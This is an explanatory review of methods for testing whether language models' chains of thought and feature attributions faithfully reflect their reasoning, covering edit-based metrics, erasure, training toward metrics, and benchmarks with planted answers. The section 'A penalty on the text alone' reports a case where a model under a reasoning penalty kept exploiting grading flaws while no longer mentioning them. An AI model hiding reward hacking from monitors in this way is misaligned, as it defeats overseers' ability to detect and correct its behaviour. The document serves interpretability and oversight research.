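A chain of thought could always pass the hint test by repeating the whole question, hint included. The test's results are also sensitive to what counts as a mention of the hint, which is why Sun and colleagues leave it out of their study.

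Instead they use four tests that edit the chain of thought and have the model answer again. The score is the probability of the model's original answer before the edit minus its probability afterwards. If the answer depends on the reasoning, damaging the reasoning should cause a large drop, but rewording it should change nothing. The table gives the average scores of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model from 2025, on school science questions (OpenBookQA) and logic puzzles (LogiQA):

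| Test | Edit | Ideal score | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut off a third of the text | High | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Filler Token | Replace all of the text with dots | High | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Adding Mistake | Replace a word with its opposite | High | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part | Zero | −0.02 | −0.14 |

On the science questions, Gemma's confidence in its answer is nearly as high when a row of dots replaces its reasoning, so it can probably produce most of the answers without the reasoning. On the logic puzzles, the reasoning matters a great deal, though it often leads to a wrong answer (accuracy was 50 percent, against 83 percent on the science questions). Cutting off a third of the text has about as much effect as removing all of it, perhaps because most of the effect comes from the end, where the reasoning reaches its conclusion.

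The parametric test, which Tutek and others introduced in 2025, erases knowledge from the model:

1. Split the chain of thought into steps.
2. Train a copy of the model to make the important words of one step less probable, while holding its predictions on unrelated steps close to the original.
3. Ask the question again and note whether the answer changes.
4. Repeat with a fresh copy for each of the other steps.

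In the original version, the reasoning counts as faithful if erasing any step changes the answer. Sun and colleagues also use the share of steps whose erasure changes the answer. For Gemma, this share averaged 0.21 on the science questions and 0.51 on the logic puzzles.

This test examines the model more directly than the edits do, but it cannot detect influences on the answer that the text doesn't express. It also works poorly for mathematics and code, because erasing a number or a plus sign may damage unrelated calculations. It takes about 20 minutes per question on one graphics card, compared with 0.04 seconds for the dots.

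### Training a model toward one metric

Earlier studies compared such metrics on fixed texts and found that they often disagree. Sun and colleagues wanted to know what happens to the other metrics when a model improves on one of them. They used Gemma 3 4B and two slightly older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained each as follows:

1. The model writes 40 chains of thought for each training question.
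2. One metric scores them, and the researchers keep the best and the worst.
3. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the best one. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to prefer the best one to the worst.

DPO minimizes

−log σ( β × [ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − ln(π(l)/π₀(l))] )

Here w is the best chain of thought and l is the worst, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, limits how far the model drifts from the original. The loss falls when w gains probability relative to l.

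Gain transfer is the change in metric fⱼ after training toward metric fᵢ:

δ(fᵢ, fⱼ) = fⱼ(c′) − fⱼ(c)

where c is the original model's chain of thought and c′ is the trained model's. For example, when Llama trained toward Early Answering with DPO, its Adding Mistake score on the science questions rose from 0.097 to 0.122, a transfer of about 0.026. Its Filler Token score fell by 0.001.

The sixth metric, CC-SHAP, leaves the text unchanged and uses Shapley values to compute how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the chain of thought. It then checks whether the two sets of contributions are similar. Sun and colleagues used it only for evaluation because of the computation it requires. This reason is slightly odd because, by their own timings, the erasure test takes four times as long.

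Training usually worked on its own terms. DPO improved the metric it aimed at in 29 of 30 cases and supervised fine-tuning in 26 of 30. The next table shows gains on the science questions, averaged over the three models and both training methods, with the metric used in training in bold:

| Trained toward | Early Answering | Filler Token | Adding Mistake | Paraphrasing | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
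| Early Answering | **0.029** | 0.019 | −0.004 | −0.002 | 0.032 |
| Filler Token | 0.030 | **0.018** | 0.011 | −0.002 | 0.040 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.023 | 0.013 | **0.036** | −0.019 | 0.010 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.023 | 0.020 | −0.005 | **0.009** | 0.021 |
| Erasure | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.003 | −0.019 | **0.048** |

Scores on Early Answering and Filler Token improved regardless of which measure was the training target, and training toward one of these two improved the other about as much as targeting that other measure directly. Both edits remove text, so the two may measure nearly the same thing. Paraphrasing scores improved, on average, only when Paraphrasing was the target.

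Sun and colleagues suggest that Paraphrasing conflicts with Adding Mistake because Paraphrasing rewards a model for ignoring changes in wording, while the other edits reward it for reacting to changes. That is plausible, but the two metrics don't necessarily conflict. Training toward Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in all six runs on the science questions, but in only two of six on the logic puzzles.

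Training toward Early Answering lowered Qwen's Adding Mistake score on the science questions by about 0.07 but raised Gemma's and Llama's.

### Is erasure a better target?

The paper's main conclusion is that the two groups of metrics tend to improve together, but erasure is the more reliable training target. Training toward an editing metric improved the erasure score in 40 of 48 cases. Training toward erasure improved the contextual metrics, including CC-SHAP, in 47 of 55 cases.

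The second count leaves out one run that the first includes, Llama with supervised fine-tuning on the logic puzzles. That run lowered four of the five contextual metrics. The success rates are 83 percent for the editing metrics and 80 percent for erasure if both counts include the run, and 82 and 85 percent if both leave it out. The evidence that erasure is the more consistent target is therefore weak.

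A better argument for erasure is that training toward it improved Early Answering and Filler Token in all 11 remaining runs, producing more than 80 percent of the gain from training toward those two directly. But training toward Filler Token also produced about 80 percent of the erasure gain from direct training, and Filler Token takes a tiny fraction of the time to compute.

Most of these gains are small. Sun and colleagues checked 50 of the changes on each dataset and found that 43 were statistically distinguishable from zero, but some of those were declines. The check resampled only the test questions, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

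Larger effects appeared when the researchers combined two trained versions of Llama by adding together their changes in weights:

| Model | Early Answering | Filler Token | Adding Mistake | Paraphrasing (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.022 |
| Trained toward Early Answering | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | −0.004 |
| Trained toward Filler Token | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.011 |
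| The last two combined | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.040 |

Each of the two trained models was closer to the ideal on Paraphrasing than the original, but their combination was further away. The same happened with all six combinations the researchers tried, including those that included the model trained toward Paraphrasing. The combined models seem to depend more on the exact wording of their reasoning, which helps on three of the tests and hurts on the fourth.

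### What the gains mean

Training toward one of the four editing metrics improved another in 96 of 144 cases. One would expect about half if the metrics had nothing in common, and far more than 96 if they measured the same thing. Sun and colleagues conclude that the metrics capture related but distinct properties, and that a gain on one shouldn't count as a gain in faithfulness generally.

Even the shared part may not be faithfulness. Suppose two of the 40 chains of thought reach the same answer and have the same length. They become identical once dots replace the text, so Filler Token gives a higher score to the one that made the model more confident. A text that consisted only of "The answer is B" could score as well as a detailed argument for B.

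Consistent with this, the researchers found on inspection that most gains on the editing metrics came from better agreement between the reasoning and the answer. In one example, the model correctly chose a spa trip as a good strategy for improving health. Before training, its reasoning was that the main benefit of a spa is often aesthetic and might not improve health. After training, its reasoning included the given fact that rest is good for health. The new text supports the answer better, but it could still be a justification for an answer already chosen. Accuracy on the science questions also rose in every run, by 6 to 8 points on average, so some of the improvement may just be better reasoning.

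The earlier deletion experiments kept either the model or the explanation fixed. Here training changes both at once, because the same network writes the reasoning and gives the answer. A higher score can mean the text describes the model more accurately, or that the model follows its text more closely. The second outcome is also useful to someone who monitors the text, but it is a change in how the model works.

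Sun and colleagues don't claim that any of the metrics is valid, since nobody knows the model's true reasoning. Some researchers get around this by editing models so that they know in advance which reasoning is faithful. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness metrics to choose worked examples for prompts. The examples included explanations that a model wrote after the answer instead of before it. The metrics often gave different results for the same explanation, so the choice of metric changed both which examples went into the prompt and how much they helped. But the model had originally got these questions wrong, and the researchers had it write new explanations for the correct answers. It is unclear what would make an explanation faithful when the model didn't give the answer being explained.

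### A penalty on the text alone

All of Sun and colleagues' training targets depend on the model's answers as well as its text. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a training signal acted on the text itself. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of solving the task, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Words associated with such shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

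Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in the forum series *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more common.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the word count was. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that their number grew by the same 26 percent:

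| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Under these assumptions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. Anyone judging the model by its vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even as its behaviour got worse.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

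This is another, especially simple case of Goodhart's law. A text that never mentions a shortcut gets the lowest possible penalty, whatever the model does, just as an explanation that never changes gets the best stability score. Metrics that include the model's answer make it harder to score well by omitting shortcuts, but it is still possible. For example, a chain of thought could omit a shortcut and still do well on Sun and colleagues' editing tests if the rest of the text determined the answer.

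Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Training on the text does not always go wrong. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o look for shortcuts in the reasoning of a stronger language model, o3-mini. They report that making this kind of monitor part of the training reward produced more capable and better aligned agents when optimization was light. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) mentions a framework for determining when developers can train on a chain of thought without making it much harder to read. Readable reasoning can still omit shortcuts, so developers also need to check the model's solutions for them.

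## Tests with a planted answer

Nobody can check whether a chain of thought left out the real cause of an answer without knowing that cause. Some researchers therefore build a model around a mechanism they chose and test whether an explanation method finds it.

Zhou and Shah compare tests with a planted answer to ordinary accuracy. A classifier labels a film review, and the tester compares its label with the correct one, which the classifier never sees. If the classifier could see the correct label, it could score 100 percent by copying it. Metrics such as comprehensiveness have no hidden correct answer, so a beam search can optimize them directly.

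A test with a planted mechanism uses privileged information, which the explainer lacks. Some explanation still scores best on the metric, so the definition-evaluation duality holds in principle, but the explainer can't compute its own score to search for that explanation. A public benchmark that always plants the same few words loses this protection, because a developer can write an explainer that looks for them.

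### Planting a feature in the training data

Adding a feature to the data isn't enough. Suppose researchers stamp a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer. A model trained on these images might use the watermark, but it might also use the tumour, and then an explainer would be right to ignore the watermark. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solve this in two steps:

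1. They keep each image's label with probability r and otherwise switch it to the opposite label. If r is 0.5, the labels are coin flips, and nothing in the original image helps to predict them.
2. They alter the images to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image that is now positive.

A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50 percent for coin-flip labels. A much higher accuracy therefore shows that the model uses the watermark. (On 100 test images, the chance of guessing 70 or more correctly is about 1 in 25,000.)

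Zhou and colleagues object that two earlier benchmarks skipped the first step. One is from Yang's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), and the other is a 2020 dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A model they trained on the 2020 dataset was accurate with the background alone, the animal alone, or both. An explainer that highlighted the animal would therefore have failed that benchmark, even though it might have been correct.

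They also allow for models that use the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a model can use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when the watermark is missing there. An explanation that highlights the empty top edge is then correct.

For their main image experiment, they trained 100 networks to tell similar bird species apart, using randomly assigned labels and one of five alterations, such as blurring or a watermark. Seventy of the networks were more than 95 percent accurate, so nearly all the attribution should have fallen within the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 percent of the image, where a random map would have placed about 40 percent. The measure is a little harsh because it adds up absolute values, so faint noise over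 thousands of pixels can outweigh a bright spot in the right place.

For text, they gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model was over 97 percent accurate, but the articles received only 8.6 percent of its total attention, close to their 7.9 percent share of the words. One possible reason is that this network mixes information from neighbouring words before it computes attention, so attention to a nearby noun may also include information from the article.

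Systems that select a rationale before predicting did much better, and most found the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, one type of system often selected useless articles from the other half and missed some of the useful ones.

### Three kinds of shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) adds synthetic examples to the original data, making each dataset 20 percent larger. In these examples, invented words determine the label in one of three ways: a single word gives the label, a word counts only if a second word is also present, or the order of two words decides the label.

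They check that the model learned the shortcut by testing it on texts whose labels depend on nothing else. Their models scored at least 99.7 percent, while models trained on the original data scored 50 percent. Precision is the share of the planted words that an explainer ranks at the top, in as many places as there are planted words. These are the results on SST for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time:

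| Explainer | Model | Single word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Gradient × input does better than the gradient on the LSTM but worse on BERT, so testing only one model would lead to the wrong choice for the other. A small detail of the calculation can matter as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a word is a vector, and the table uses its Euclidean length. Averaging the vector's entries instead lowers the precision for BERT to between 0.41 and 0.45, probably because positive and negative entries cancel.

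### How the beam search did

Zhou and Shah used coin-flip labels to test their own explainer on film reviews. They planted a word such as "excellent" or "awful", a sentence such as "Not worth the money!", or replacements throughout the text, which turned articles into "a" or "the" and punctuation marks into periods or commas. In some trials they altered both classes, and in others only the positive one. The table shows precision:

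| Explainer | Word, both classes | Word, one class | Sentence, both classes | Sentence, one class | Replacements, both classes | Replacements, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Beam search | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
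| Random | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

They attribute the uneven results to a mismatch between the planted mechanism and the deletion metrics that the search optimizes. If only positive reviews contain an extra sentence, deleting it produces a typical negative review, so the search finds exactly the planted words. If each class has its own extra sentence, deleting "I like this movie" does not insert "Not worth the money!", just as deleting "the" does not insert "a", so the result resembles neither class.

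This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the perfect score for single words planted in both classes. Redundancy may be another cause. A model can recognize "Not worth the money!" by the word "money" alone, and it may be able to classify most of the reviews with replacements by their punctuation. An explanation that ranks only those clues highly would describe the model correctly and still get a low precision, because the test requires every planted word to rank highly, while accuracy proves only that the model uses some of the planted material.

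Averaged over the six trials, beam search and LIME both have a precision of 0.79. So although beam search had better deletion scores on ordinary reviews, it didn't find more of the planted words overall. It didn't do worse either, which is some reassurance about Goodhart's law.

### Testing the metrics

Researchers can also plant an answer to test a metric. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

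D(F) = P(F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v)

To measure this, one needs pairs in which the more faithful explanation is already known, and Chan and colleagues call this a paradox. Their way out is to compare the output of a real explainer with random numbers, on the assumption that the real explainer is nearly always more faithful. If the assumption fails for a fraction ε of the pairs, the estimate is off by at most ε. They tested six metrics on 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset:

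| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, a simpler network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% |
| Insertion correlation | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| Share of words removed before a flip | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Deletion correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Decision flip by top word | 8.1% | 10.5% |

The last row looks worse than it is because ties count as failures. Most pairs tie, since removing one word rarely changes the decision.

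Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which also need few runs of the model. But distinguishing a working explainer from random numbers is easy, and a metric that does so may still be unable to rank two working explainers. The result for insertion correlation is also hard to reconcile with Zhou and Shah's experiment, where random attributions scored best on a similar metric. The results may differ because Chan and colleagues use the sizes of the attributions, while Zhou and Shah use only their ranks.

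*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports much lower diagnosticity for normalized comprehensiveness (0.394) and normalized sufficiency (0.349). "Soft" versions of the two metrics scored 0.529 and 0.462, respectively.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit what a language model knows instead of using random words, which don't make a believable explanation in English. They make one copy of the model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric passes if it scores this explanation higher for the first copy than for the second. They call the share of tests a metric passes its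 causal diagnosticity, which would be 0.50 for random guessing.

They tested two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on questions about facts, counting, reasoning in several steps, and analogies. These are the results for the first three tasks:

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
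| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.490 | 0.540 |
| Adding Mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Early Answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Filler Token | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |

In Zaman and Srivastava's figures, Paraphrasing exceeds 0.50 across all models and tasks, including scores of 0.561 and 0.509 on the analogies, although they write that no metric does. The margins are small, and only five of its eight results are statistically significant. No metric was significantly better than chance on questions that took several steps.

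On facts, Filler Token does very well with one model and badly with the other, Gemma. It favours whichever explanation makes the model more confident, and Gemma was usually more confident with the explanation that contradicted the edit.

This test depends on the edits working, so Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did for facts, but in fewer than half the cases for analogies, so the analogy results provide little evidence about the metrics. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations themselves, because the models' own explanations often did not mention the edited fact. In November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still described faithfulness as an open validation problem.

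### Randomizing the network

A simpler test requires knowing only that the model is broken. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorize. A map that stays the same in either test can't be showing what the network learned.

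The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while it computes the gradient, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients were harder to judge because the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the pattern of positive and negative values changed almost at once.

An explainer that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass this test, so passing proves little. Failing may also prove less than it seems, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the outcome depends on the images. When each image held several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for trained networks and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without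 Explaining* (2026) cites the principle behind the test in arguing that a check on an explanation must be able to refute that explanation.

### Networks compiled from programs

Researchers can also write the whole mechanism themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes the share of letters so far that are "x", so "xacx" gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer marks every "x" with a 1 and a later layer averages the marks. Researchers can then check any claim about where the network stores the marks against the program. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their networks.

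Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and keep each variable in a separate place. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by compressing them. A compressed sorting network was still almost perfectly accurate, but it stored each item's target position in a different form, so the original program no longer described it exactly.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) contains 86 ordinary-looking networks trained to follow known circuits. The training uses interchange interventions to make chosen components behave like the circuit's variables, and it penalizes any other component that affects the output. Without the penalty, other components affected the output. Even with the penalty, setting those components to zero could change the output, so the planted circuit may not be the whole mechanism.

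On 16 of these networks, ACDC, which finds circuits by intervening on connections, clearly beat another method, subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits people had worked out by hand, had found the two about equal. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were unusually small, which may have hurt subnetwork probing because it relies on gradients. ACDC's lead may therefore be partly due to how the networks were trained.

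### From the altered model to the original

People can plant only mechanisms that they can describe and build into a model. Bastings and colleagues chose to plant words partly because highlighting can show them, and they doubt that anyone could recognize even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. A model that weighs hundreds of weak clues is much harder to imitate. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests attributions in a fully synthetic setting, acknowledges that the setting may seem primitive compared with real data.

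Planting an answer also changes the model. When labels are assigned by coin flip, a network has nothing to learn about birds or films, so it probably works more simply than the network people want to understand. Mixing synthetic examples with real ones changes the model less. In the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on the original task by at most 0.6 points on average. Even then, the results for the LSTM would have been a poor predictor of the results for BERT.

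Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. Zhou and colleagues suggest that before using an explainer on a real model, developers should train a similar model that has to rely on a known feature and check that the explainer finds it. If the explainer misses a watermark that accounts for nearly all of a model's accuracy, developers have little reason to trust it to find an unknown artefact.
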